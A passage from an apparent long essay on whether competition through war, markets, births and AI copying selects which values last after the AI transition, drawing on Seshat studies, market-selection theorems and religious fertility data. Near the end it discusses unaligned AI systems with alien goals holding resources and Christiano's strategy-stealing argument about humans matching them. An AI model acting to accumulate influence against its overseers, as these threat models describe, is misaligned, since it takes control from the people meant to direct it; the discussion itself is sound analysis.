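Chance also affects which values last, especially when there are few competitors. In a standard model from population genetics, the Moran process, at each step one member copies itself and the copy replaces a member picked at random. A neutral value's chance of eventually taking over the whole population equals its starting share. So if one power in ten is fanatical and fanaticism makes no difference to copying, fanaticism has a 10 per cent chance of taking over. If the fanatical power is 5 per cent less likely to copy itself than each of the others, the chance is still about 8 per cent. With 100 fanatical powers among 1,000 and the same handicap, the chance is practically zero. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs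 chance only when the advantage per generation is well above one divided by the number of competitors.

Archaeologists have looked for this kind of luck in pottery. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes Neiman's study of decoration on ceramics made in southern Illinois between 200 BC and AD 600. The method compares the diversity in a sample with what random copying alone would produce. A good match suggests drift, which is change by chance, and a mismatch suggests selection. Serbia's population may have fallen sharply between two Neolithic cultures, the Starčevo and the Vinča. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* suggests that this might explain why their pottery differs, since styles that were rare before a collapse can become dominant by chance when numbers recover.

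The AI transition could be a bottleneck of this sort. If only three or four powers come out of it with advanced AI, competition among them will filter values poorly, and whatever those few happen to believe could spread widely. This weakens the sceptic's fourth premise, that the starting point has no lasting effect.

### When inheritance wins

A value that costs its holders something can outlast competition if at least one of these conditions holds.

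1. Little variation: the competitors hardly differ in how strongly they hold the value.
2. Small advantage: rivals without the value grow only slightly faster.
3. Little time: competition stops, or starts to reward something else, before the advantage has added up.
4. Strong transmission: people take up the value faster than competition removes it.

Researchers can measure how much norms vary between groups. For *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 herders from four ethnic groups in northern Kenya about 49 social norms. Between 9 and 21 per cent of the variation lay between ethnic groups, and no more than 6 per cent between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group. Estimates for countries, based on the World Values Survey, run from 10 to 20 per cent. Competition between countries can act only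 on the variation between them, so it is at most a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone within each country agreed and no two countries did. Handley and Mathew nevertheless think that this much variation is enough for competition between groups to have shaped norms of cooperation. It is about ten times the genetic variation between comparable groups. A state that gave all its AI systems the same values would differ more sharply from its rivals, and selection between states would become stronger.

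An advantage can also shrink during selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares a population whose members never change their behaviour with one in which the losing side learns. Learning closes the gap between the two sides, which weakens selection. Suppose the fanatics in the earlier example start with the same handicap and keep their hatreds, but copy their rivals' economic policy and so remove a tenth of the remaining gap in each period. Their share falls from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent and then stops falling.

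Selection adds up over time only while it keeps favouring the same values. A value that gains 2 per cent a year for a century and loses 2 per cent a year for the next ends where it began. Assadi's point about rapid technological change rests on the same fact. A value with a disadvantage of 0.1 per cent a year would take thousands of years of steady conditions to disappear, and few political or military advantages have lasted that long.

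Transmission gets stronger when it happens more often. Frank notes that the more rounds of change occur within groups for each round of selection between them, the more the internal change dominates. If serious wars come once a century and parents raise children every 25 years, families and schools pass on values four times for each war. But strong transmission does not guarantee that a value will survive intact. Nettle describes experiments in which each person retells a story to the next, so nobody has more successors than anyone else. Within a few retellings, the story often bears little relation to the original, and the changes run in consistent directions.

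Exact copying would prevent that kind of drift, but it would leave a handicap exposed to selection. In the Price equation, perfect copying makes the transmission term zero, so only selection can change the population's average. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. When successors can differ from their parents in any way, fitness need not rise and may fall towards zero. Harris then adds two assumptions: that fitness has an upper limit, and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of successors just like itself. Fitness then climbs to the highest level that any reachable design has. Faithful inheritance therefore protects a value that lowers fitness only if its holders' rivals cannot outgrow them, so a dominant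 power able to copy its values exactly is a different case from several such powers in competition.

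## What war and conquest have selected

The history of war is the obvious place to look for evidence of how strongly selection has acted on real societies. Conquest can take everything a society has within a few years, and historians can trace it across several millennia. If military rivalry gradually removes whatever does not help people win, the record of states and empires should show it.

### A simulation of war and empire

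*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tries to explain where large states arose in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. A state of millions of strangers depends on habits and institutions that take effort and resources to maintain, such as a professional bureaucracy, schools that train officials, or trust in people from other ethnic groups. These "ultrasocial" traits tend to decay, because a group that trusts outsiders is easily exploited by one that helps only its own members. The paper proposes that war preserved these traits, because societies that lost them also lost territory.

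Their simulation divides the land into squares 100 kilometres across, of which 2,647 can support farming. Each farming square starts as an independent community with a list of ultrasocial traits, each present or absent. A community has a small chance of gaining a trait it lacks and a much larger chance of losing one it has, so without war nearly all the traits would become rare.

Neighbouring communities then fight. A state's power grows with the number of squares it holds multiplied by the average number of ultrasocial traits in them, and defenders in the mountains get a bonus. If the attacker's power is 30 and the defender's is 10, the attack succeeds with a probability of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or one half. An attacker weaker than the defender always fails. The winner annexes the square, which sometimes also adopts the winner's traits. Good military technology makes adoption more likely.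 The technology starts on the edge of the Eurasian steppe, where nomads fought on horseback, and spreads outwards. Big states with few ultrasocial traits are the most likely to fall apart. In the Price equation's terms, transmission makes the traits rarer, while selection by war makes them more common.

To check the simulation's results, Turchin and colleagues mapped every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres at intervals of a century. They counted how often each farming square lay inside such a state in each of three millennia, which gave 7,941 data points. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in these counts. It accounted for 48 per cent without the mountains, 16 per cent when military technology no longer affected whether the losers' culture disappeared, and 17 per cent when the technology started in random places instead of beside the steppe.

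That is a remarkable fit for a model with twelve adjustable numbers, only four of which matter much. But Turchin and colleagues assumed that ultrasocial traits win wars, and they had no measurements of trust or bureaucracy for the 2,647 squares. They compared the model with the maps only on the location of large states, so the fit shows that war of this kind would have put those states in roughly the right places. Another cause that spread outwards from the steppe might produce the same pattern.

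### Seventeen explanations compared

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared war with other explanations for a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and the sophistication of its government. The data came from Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies in a standard form, and covered 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE.

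The 17 candidate causes came from long-standing theories. Some scholars think states grew because people needed someone to organise irrigation, trade or roads. Others point to class conflict, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, farming, or war with outsiders. Turchin and colleagues used each society's conditions in one century to predict its outcomes in the next. A variable that improves such a forecast is more likely to be a cause than one that merely rises at the same time as the outcome. They tried every combination of the 17, more than 100,000 in all.

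War and farming explained the outcomes best. The arrival of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on all three outcomes, and the range of a society's weapons and armour, the productivity of its farming and the time since its people took up farming also contributed. On a score that penalises extra variables, the best models combining farming and war beat the best ones combining farming and public services by 23 to 63 points, where a gap of 10 is normally decisive. The winning models explained about 90 per cent of the variation, much of it because a large society usually stays large for another century. With that effect excluded, the figure was still 58 to 71 per cent.

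The timing fits as well. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of around 3 million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did, whereas large states usually appeared about two thousand years after farming. In Hawaii, several chiefdoms shared the islands when Captain Cook arrived in 1778. Soon afterwards one of their rulers, Kamehameha I, obtained Western weapons and conquered the others.

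In *Rise of the war machines*, a study of almost 10,000 years of military technology in the same databank, world population, contact between regions, ironworking and horse riding all predicted changes in military technology. The size and government of individual states played no major part, which counts against the possibility that the causation runs the other way, with large states inventing better weapons.

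### How far to trust the databases

Missing evidence is the worst problem with data of this kind. In 2019 several of the same researchers used Seshat to argue in *Nature* that societies became complex before they believed in moralising gods. Critics found that the analysis had treated missing evidence about such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them, and that the conclusion depended on this choice. The researchers retracted the paper in 2021. For the 2022 study they used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values so that the result reflects the uncertainty. This is the right remedy, but it adds no new evidence about societies that left almost none.

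A list of weapons may also be a poor measure of war. Turchin and colleagues reply that people buy expensive armour when their neighbours threaten them, and that their index has a correlation above 0.9 with a separate measure of how intense warfare was. To avoid choosing convenient cases, they took regions from ten parts of the world and made sure that each part included places where complex societies arose early, late and in between. They concede that causation is notoriously difficult to establish. A cause outside the seventeen they coded could still have produced both the cavalry and the empires.

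The finding about war has few independent checks. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, lists sixteen works on the evolution of social complexity. Eight are quantitative, and six of those draw on the Seshat databank. *The two types of society* largely replicated earlier findings about how societies cluster into types, using a different statistical method but the same databank. The finding about war is the best available, but a systematic error in Seshat could undermine much of it.

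### How many centuries a custom needs

The long lag between cavalry and empire suggests that selection by war is slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated its speed from records of warfare in New Guinea. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, about 35 per cent of men died from war, and 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each generation of 25 years. Across the peoples studied, the share of groups that disappeared each generation ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. Richerson (2016), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, reports their conclusion that, at such rates, a custom that helps its group could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years.

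A rough calculation shows why the answer is about that size. Suppose that 16.7 per cent of clans without the custom die out in each generation, that clans with it never do, and that surviving clans split to fill the empty land. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.833, or 1.2, per generation. The custom takes about 25 generations, or 630 years, to spread from 1 per cent of clans to half, and about 930 years to reach 90 per cent. Few customs can make that much difference. If the custom only halves the risk of extinction, it takes about 1,200 years to reach half of clans.

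Even these figures may overstate selection. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, explains that a defeated clan mostly scatters and joins other clans where its members have relatives. These neighbours speak the same language and share most of their beliefs, so even ferocious war between such groups does almost nothing to change what people believe. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, and could hardly have so many if whole peoples often wiped each other out. Turchin thinks the mountains and forests keep wars there small. On the open steppe, by contrast, Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers replaced one another over thousands of kilometres.

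Customs can spread faster when people copy the winners or move to live among them. Richerson treats both as forms of selection between groups, alongside extinction. In the Price equation, copying counts as transmission, and the copier has a choice. Santana and colleagues (2016) point out in a comment on Richerson's article that less successful groups usually adopt only some of the winners' traits, and that selection between groups may not explain which ones. Their example is religious syncretism, in which people mix an incoming religion with their own.

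### Means or ends

War seems to have selected mainly for means that can serve many different goals. The traits in the 2013 simulation, such as officials, schools and trust across ethnic lines, are nearly all of this kind. The outcomes in the 2022 study are sizes and structures. Richerson cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that territorial states beat empires and feudal lordships because they were better at raising money for war. A king with a good tax office can spend the revenue on crusades, canals or his own pleasure.

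Strong states have also held very different creeds. Turchin and colleagues name Zoroastrianism in Persia, Confucianism in Han China and Buddhism in Maurya India as religions that helped to unite the many peoples of some of the first very large empires. Their followers disagreed about whether a god made the world, what happens after death and how a person ought to live. After 1868 Japan copied Western armies and railways while its government promoted reverence for the emperor. The United States and the Soviet Union won the same war in 1945, then spent four decades as the world's two strongest states with opposite ideas of a just society.

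One objection is that the Soviet Union lost in the end. Richerson notes that democracies have been replacing autocracies over the past two centuries, perhaps partly because they are more likely to win wars. Their leaders seem to choose wars more carefully, and their soldiers seem to fight better even after allowing for wealth. This is the most direct evidence that war has favoured a political value, and it deserves some weight. Still, there have been only a handful of wars among great powers in those two centuries, so luck could have played a large part, and a cautious dictator could also learn to pick winnable wars.

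Religion is a harder case for the view that war selects only means, because believers presumably cared about pleasing their gods for its own sake. According to a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, another Seshat study from 2022 found that war between groups was a major cause of both moralising religions and complex societies. But the study in *Science Advances* found no sign that belief in punishing gods made societies larger or better organised. If the belief gave states no such advantage, it may have spread through conversion rather than selection, because people under threat found it convincing. Even if war did select for moralising religion, it favoured a belief that some god punishes wrongdoing and left open which god, and much of what counted as wrong.

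The effect of competition is clearest in norms about fighting. Handley and Mathew found that the Kenyan herders in their survey cooperated less with groups whose norms differed from their own, and that differences over raiding mattered about three times as much as differences in the customs that mark identity. Among the Turkana, one of these peoples, raiders admire a man who steals cattle from another ethnic group and condemn one who steals from a distant section of the Turkana, though the raiders' own section would share the spoils either way. The rule about whom one may rob is close to a terminal value, so selection seems to have shaped morality to some extent.

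If war consistently changed how people regard their enemies, larger and more warlike societies should treat enemies differently from small ones. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, recorded which kinds of enemy people killed in war in 73 societies. Population, levels of government and centralisation predicted little or nothing about indiscriminate killing, and formal armies and territorial expansion had no strong relationship with it either. With 73 patchy records, the study could have missed a modest effect, but its results don't support the idea that millennia of selection pushed societies towards either sparing or massacring their enemies.

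### The rarity of conquest since 1945

Selection by war also requires that losing states disappear or change. According to Fazal's *State Death*, nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, but conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945. South Vietnam, which the North conquered in 1975, is the exception usually cited. She attributes much of the decline in conquest to a norm against it that the United States has backed. Even before 1945, she finds, a state's power was a surprisingly poor predictor of its survival. Position mattered more, and states between two rivals were especially likely to disappear because each rival feared that the other would seize them.

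This is a problem for the sceptic, because if strength hardly predicted survival, selection for whatever made states strong was probably weak. Better values would not have saved a state that vanished because it lay between two empires.

States still die in other ways. The Weaker Party's *What's the difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal's observation that voluntary unions, like those of Germany and Yemen, and voluntary break-ups, like those of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, now far outnumber violent deaths. Such endings can change which values prevail. East Germans had watched their western neighbours grow rich, and in 1990 they joined West Germany and adopted its constitution. No army imposed the change, but decades of economic rivalry did much to bring it about.

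Any forecast depends on what caused the long peace. A notice from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, describes the political scientist Douglas Lemke's data on groups that have held territory since 1810, including unrecognised ones such as Somaliland. The norm of sovereignty after 1945 seems to have lowered the death rates of these groups more than those of recognised states. This is odd if the norm exists to protect states, so the peace may have other causes, such as nuclear weapons. On Fazal's own explanation, the peace is fragile because the norm could erode if American power or preferences changed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, she warned in *The Return of Conquest?* that letting Russia absorb the country could lead states to use force over borders more often.

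Conquest has been rare for eighty years, a short time compared with the five thousand years of conquest before it, and a sceptic can reasonably expect it to become common again. While it stays rare, though, the slow selection seen in New Guinea stops accumulating, and the AI transition may well begin and end in that time.

### North Korea

North Korea shows that economic failure can matter little to a state that nobody dares to attack. In the early 1970s people in the two Koreas had roughly similar incomes, so the North, with just under a third of the peninsula's population, produced about that share of its output. South Korea's central bank now estimates that the North's economy is less than a fiftieth the size of the South's. In the simple model, this means the South has had a very large selection advantage, about 6 per cent a year, for half a century. Yet the North holds the same territory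 as at the 1953 armistice, and the same family still rules it. The regime even survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

North Korea survived because attacking it was too dangerous. Its artillery could shell Seoul long before it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and China has been an ally throughout. The regime responded to military pressure by putting scarce money into missiles and bombs, but it gave up very little of its official ideology or its cult of the ruling family, and the weapons now protect both. This example doesn't show whether AI will make such protection cheaper or easier to break.

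North Korea is only one country, so it is weak evidence. It also depends on Chinese food, fuel and tolerance, and it could still be absorbed by its richer neighbour, as East Germany was. So far, though, its regime has kept its values in force over more than half of the Korean peninsula's land with less than 2 per cent of the peninsula's output.

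## Which preferences gain wealth and numbers

Economic competition can make a value more common by making its holders richer or by giving them more successors. Selection on values may be stricter for firms, families and investors than war has made it for states, because they can't use weapons to protect themselves when they fail economically. North Korea's rulers, by contrast, stayed in power through half a century of economic failure because their military deterred attack.

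### Success that nobody planned

Competition can favour successful conduct without anyone intending it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might think they had planned well. If someone moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, although nobody has changed roads.

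Similarly, a firm that makes a profit survives, whether the profit came from careful reasoning, a hunch or an accident, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. The owners of profitable firms can have very different goals. One bakery may support a convent, and another may belong to a man saving for a yacht. Alchian says firms copy whatever successful rivals seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up on prices, and he treats this imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity.

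Long survival can also be luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A family bank that has lasted a century may likewise have survived by luck alone.

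The firms that aim hardest at profit are not always the ones that survive. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a model by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which some firms set their dividends to maximize the owners' expected gain. These firms keep only a limited reserve, and sooner or later a run of losses bankrupts them. Firms that follow other rules can have a chance of surviving indefinitely. More generally, how much an actor spends now and how much it saves is half of what determines whether it survives.

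### Which investors survive

The other half is how accurately the actor predicts events. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a version of this result for one kind of economy, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended it to a much wider class. Their traders live forever, and in each period one of several events happens, such as a dry or a wet summer. Markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible event at the going price. The total amount of goods never grows past a fixed limit or shrinks towards nothing.

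Traders differ in their beliefs and patience. Economists measure patience by the discount factor, β, the weight a person gives to satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction now. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) work through a simple case in which a trader with a β of 0.96 consumes 4 per cent of her wealth each year. She invests the rest, dividing it among the possible events in proportion to how likely she thinks each one is.

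Suppose that half of all summers are dry. An accurate trader puts half her investment on dry and half on wet. A dogmatist, who will always believe that the chance of a dry summer is 60 per cent, puts 60 per cent on dry and 40 per cent on wet. They pay the same prices, so if they are equally patient, only the division of their bets can change their relative wealth. A dry summer multiplies his wealth relative to hers by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a wet summer multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After one of each, his relative wealth is 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, of what it was, a loss of about 2 per cent a year.

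The exact measure of this loss is the relative entropy between the truth and the trader's beliefs. For the dogmatist it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.0204 a period, and it is zero only for someone whose beliefs are right. Blume and Easley subtract it from the logarithm of β to get a survival index:

$$\text{survival index}=\ln\beta-\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here *p* is the true chance of event *k*, and *q* is the chance the trader assigns to it. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually consumes almost nothing.

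The accurate trader's index is ln 0.96, or −0.0408. The dogmatist's is ln β − 0.0204, which is higher than hers if his β is above about 0.98. In the simple version, this means he consumes less than about 2 per cent of his wealth a year while she consumes 4 per cent. Because he saves more, he eventually holds almost all the wealth, even if his beliefs never become accurate.

The index does not depend on attitude to risk. A cautious trader bets differently from a bold one, but trade keeps shifting goods towards whichever trader has the higher index. The other trader gives up a growing share of the goods to consume more in the outcomes he thinks more likely, or to consume sooner. His caution affects how fast his consumption falls, but when total goods are bounded, it still falls towards zero.

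If nobody's beliefs are right and everyone is equally patient, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth. This matches Alchian's account, in which success depends on beating actual competitors. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives the same result for agents that follow fixed investment rules without reasoning, where the winner is the agent whose rule is closest to the true probabilities.

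### How much certainty costs

The theorem implies that absolute certainty, one of the marks of fanaticism, can ruin a trader. A trader who thinks a wet summer impossible bets nothing on one, so he loses everything in the first wet summer. Milder errors take much longer to erode a trader's wealth. If the dogmatist and the accurate trader start with equal wealth and are equally patient, the time formula from the simple model gives about 225 years for the dogmatist's share to fall to 1 per cent. After 100 summers, he would still be the richer of the two, by luck, about one time in seven.

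Open-mindedness also takes time to produce an advantage. A third trader might start with no idea how common dry summers are and revise her estimate after each one. After a century in which exactly half the summers are dry, her early mistakes have cost her as much as the dogmatist's stubbornness has cost him, and each has about an eighth of what accurate beliefs would have earned. After a thousand such years, she has about a twenty-fifth and he has less than a five-hundred-millionth. Most political movements can't wait more than a century for that advantage to appear.

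*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) tries to put realistic numbers on how markets select among investors. It finds that if investors have the same preferences, those with false beliefs cannot survive in the long run, but the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate the market.

### Patience, accuracy and the aims behind them

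The survival index does not depend on what the money is for. Suppose one endowment will pay for cataract operations and another for a holy war. If their managers make the same forecasts and pay out the same fraction each year, then in the simple version the ratio between the two funds never changes.

This weakens the sceptic's second premise, that some values are a handicap. An actor that spends on what it cares about loses share of wealth only if it spends sooner than its rivals. Someone who wants a growing fortune for its own sake has no advantage over someone who reinvests just as much to build a cathedral three centuries from now.

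Some aims can wait longer than others. Feeding people who are hungry today can't be put off, whereas a movement that expects its final battle in a thousand years can save until then. Competition for wealth therefore tends to favour aims that lie in the future, some humane and some terrible.

False beliefs cost people money only when they affect decisions whose payoff depends on whether the beliefs are true. A sect may lose nothing by being wrong about the afterlife, though it loses a little at every harvest if it is wrong about crop yields. Dividing humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them" is partly a moral judgement, and practical results can't refute that part. But it might still lead people to misjudge their rivals, which can be expensive.

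### When the theorem fails

Incomplete markets are the main exception. Blume and Easley give an example in which two investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the other believes it will triple his money, so he saves more. The accurate investor cannot bet against him because nobody sells anything that would pay her for being right. Her share of their joint wealth falls from half to about 2.5 per cent by the tenth period.

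Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but the economist Tarek Coury and a co-author find more generally that in incomplete markets a range of beliefs survives, however patient the traders are, and that at least some of these beliefs never come to match the truth. Real markets are very incomplete. An investor who foresees a revolution thirty years from now will struggle to find a contract that pays out if it happens, and a government that correctly doubts its rival's ideology cannot make money from being right.

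Blume and Easley's index also doesn't account for people learning from one another. They think this is a fair simplification for fast financial markets, where people trade much more often than they change their minds. In a slow market, such as housing in the small town of Ithaca, New York, ideas may spread by imitation faster than trade can move wealth.

Unbounded growth matters more for values, because the kind of thing people want then makes a difference. In an economy that keeps growing, the index gains another term, the growth rate multiplied by a number δ. This number is higher for people whose desire for more declines more slowly as they get richer. Someone who wants a comfortable life for her family has a low δ. She expects to be rich later, so she sees little reason to save now. Someone who wants as many shrines as possible always has a use for more money and keeps saving.

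If the dogmatist in the example with the summers is as patient as the accurate trader and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, his δ must exceed hers by about 1 to make up for his mistakes. At 30 per cent growth, a difference of about 0.08 is enough. Fast growth therefore favours insatiable aims and makes errors of fact relatively unimportant.

This supports the sceptic. The locust-like values that Carlsmith fears are insatiable, but a fanatic who wants to convert or punish everyone who will ever live may be just as insatiable, and so may a philanthropist who wants as many happy lives as possible. Growth has to slow eventually, as Hanson's calculation about atoms shows, but actors who gained a large share while it lasted may keep it afterwards.

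### Births and the people who leave

Before AI, a value could also become more common because the people who held it had more children. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann based a forecast on this in his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* According to the Wilson Center's *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, he said at the book's launch there that fundamentalists' higher birth rates might reverse the spread of secularism within a century. In MercatorNet's interview *Shall the religious inherit the earth?*, he defines fundamentalists as people who read scripture literally and emphasize its most illiberal and world-denying parts.

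Religious people have more children on average. According to PhysOrg's *Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011), World Values Survey data from 82 countries show that adults who attended religious services more than once a week had an average of 2.5 children, compared with 2.01 for those who attended once a month and 1.67 for those who never attended. Strict religious groups have far more children than any of these. The number of Amish in the United States rose from 123,000 in 1991 to 249,000 in 2010, and at that rate it would reach 44 million by 2150.

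Children can leave their parents' religion, however. Suppose a population consists only of people who attend services more than once a week and people who never attend, with the numbers of children just given, and nobody converts to religion. If a fifth of the religious group's children leave in each generation, its share settles at about 40 per cent. If a third leave, the departures cancel its advantage in births and its share shrinks towards zero. The Amish could lose a much larger proportion of their children and still grow. With six children per woman and 15 per cent of them leaving, each generation would be about two and a half times the size of the last.

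The economist Robert Rowthorn turned the same idea into a model of religion, fertility and genes. In the model, people who carry one version of a gene are more likely to become or stay religious. Religious people have more children for cultural reasons, so that version spreads, and people who leave religion carry it into the secular population. Nearly everyone ends up carrying it, although the religious share settles below 100 per cent and many people may be secular. A higher rate of leaving changes the religious share but doesn't stop that version of the gene from taking over.

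Births might therefore spread a religious disposition more reliably than religious beliefs. Rowthorn told PhysOrg that he could only speculate about how the disposition would appear in secular people, perhaps as conservatism or obedience to authority. He also assumed that religious people marry only each other, and *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* makes the same assumption when it applies its own model to the question. Rowthorn's forecast therefore fits closed communities better than societies in which believers often marry outsiders.

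Kaufmann's forecasts have done badly so far. Juniewicz (2022), in *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, checked them and found that birth rates had fallen in most religious groups as well as among the secular. Kaufmann had cited a projection that the Mormon church would reach 63 million members by 2080 if it grew by 30 per cent a decade. The church grew by less than 20 per cent between 2010 and 2020, from 14.1 million to 16.7 million, and recorded 94,000 new children in 2019, down from 121,000 in 2010. Utah's birth rate, long among the highest in the country, has fallen below replacement.

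Juniewicz notes that religious families in Europe and the United States have been larger than secular ones for centuries, yet the secular share of the population has grown. If births decided which values last, the secularism of eighteenth-century France would have died out. Even so, Juniewicz expects the religious share of the world's population to rise for some decades, mainly because Africa's population is growing and that of secular East Asia is shrinking.

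Outside the strict religious groups, differences in fertility can be small, as in Finland. *Religion and Fertility* uses the country's population registers to compare people of similar age, education, home district and marital status. On average, men with no religious denomination have 0.25 fewer children than men in the state church, and women with none have 0.17 fewer than women in the church. Part of the difference between denominations comes from people who changed religion between the ages of 15 and 45.

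Two groups have done roughly what Kaufmann expected. The Old Order Anabaptists, who include the Amish, number under half a million, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, number nearly two million. The fertility rate of Haredi women in Israel has stayed at about 6.5 children per woman for a decade, even as internet use among the Haredim has spread. According to The Immanent Frame's review of Kaufmann's book, the Haredim make up a third of Israel's school-age population, which is enough to change the country's politics.

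The Amish may find it harder to keep going. Juniewicz reports that their farmland is getting expensive, and that the Amish groups with the fewest farmers also have the lowest birth rates and lose the most members. Overall, though, a smaller share of young Amish now leave. A reader's comment on the article quotes an estimate of 10 to 15 per cent in recent years, compared with 18 to 24 per cent in the past. Perhaps the people least suited to Amish life have been leaving for generations, or the outside world has become less attractive. The Amish are pacifists, so their high birth rates have not multiplied fanatics.

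### When copies replace children

AI systems make the number of successors depend on wealth, because their owners can copy them. A company can already run thousands of copies of the same model, and it can add more whenever it can pay for the computers. The Amish are a growing share of the population because they are willing to raise six children when their neighbours raise two, but an investor with no children could add a million AI workers in an afternoon with enough money.

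Exact copies also don't leave their group. In the two-group example, the religious share settled at 40 per cent because a fifth of the children left. If nobody switched groups, the one with more successors would approach 100 per cent. Copying would remove the main limit on the growth of strict groups, but it would also make their doctrine easier to change than that of the Amish, because one owner could decide to retrain a million identical systems at once.

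Juniewicz points out that if AI transforms the world within a decade or two, current birth rates hardly matter, because today's babies will not grow up in time to have much effect. The Haredi share of Israel's voters could still influence what Israel does during the AI transition, but most of those voters have already been born.

The survival theorem describes AI systems better than people, because its traders live forever and never change their preferences. A human fortune passes to heirs who may want something else, while an AI system could manage an endowment under the same instructions for centuries. If everyone has access to equally good forecasts, accuracy will no longer determine who gains wealth. Patience will matter more, and an AI system's makers can set its patience as they like.

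Suppose one owner tells the system to pay out only 0.1 per cent of the fund each year, while all other owners take 4 per cent, and everyone forecasts equally well. In the simple version, that owner's fund would grow from 1 per cent of all wealth to half in about 115 years, whatever the owner was saving for. A government could tax or seize it long before then.

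## Whether any values can copy a winning strategy

Two equally patient endowments with equally good forecasts grow at the same rate, even if one will pay for eye operations and the other for a holy war. The main reply to the sceptic extends this from money to every kind of power. On this view, people with almost any values could work, save, arm and expand as hard as their most ruthless rivals, then spend on what they care about once the competition is over.

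Carl Shulman made this argument about settling space in 2012, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano made it more generally in 2013, as Brian Tomasik (2013) recounts in *The Future of Darwinism*. In Christiano's version, an altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people would be foolish to start by making people happy while an egoist fills it with copies of himself. She should first gather resources as fast as he does, or find allies to stop him, and make people happy afterwards. Few animals can postpone their altruism like this, so a bird that feeds its neighbour's chicks does so at the expense of its own.

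A space probe could carry instructions for pursuing a purpose with very little loss of speed. Suppose a self-copying probe needs a huge library of engineering and navigation data, and instructions to build happy communities at the end of the journey add a billionth to that library. The probe also carries fuel, shielding and factories, so the extra data might slow it by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a probe without the instructions. Chance differences in the distances between stars would affect its arrival time far more.

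If this reply is right, the sceptic's second premise fails, because values that take resources to satisfy are no longer a handicap. The fourth premise, that the starting point stops mattering in the long run, fails too. A movement with a tenth of the world's resources at the start could expect about a tenth of the universe at the end, and halving its share during the AI transition would permanently halve what it gets. But by the same argument, every patient value would last equally well, including a fanatic's.

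### Christiano's assumption and Taylor's proof

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, starts from a world in which AI systems with alien goals control 1 per cent of resources and humans control the other 99. Humans might then hope to use at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources. That follows if they can "steal", or copy, the AIs' strategies, meaning that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins about as much flexible influence.

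Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money in the bank but not with a half-built cathedral. Christiano includes the word "flexible" because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need to win influence that will still be useful after they change their minds.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* provides the mathematical support. Taylor considers games in which players divide a fixed prize, nobody's share can be negative, and the rules treat all players alike. Suppose a coalition knows the strategy of everyone outside it and contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1. Taylor proves that the coalition can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize.

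Suppose there are twelve equal firms, three of which belong to a rival alliance. The other nine form three groups of three, and each group copies the alliance's strategy. If the strategy involves random choices, each group makes its own independently. All four groups now follow the same strategy under rules that treat them alike, so each expects a quarter of the prize, and the nine firms together expect three quarters. The nine don't need to be better organised than the alliance, because each firm only has to coordinate within its own group of three.

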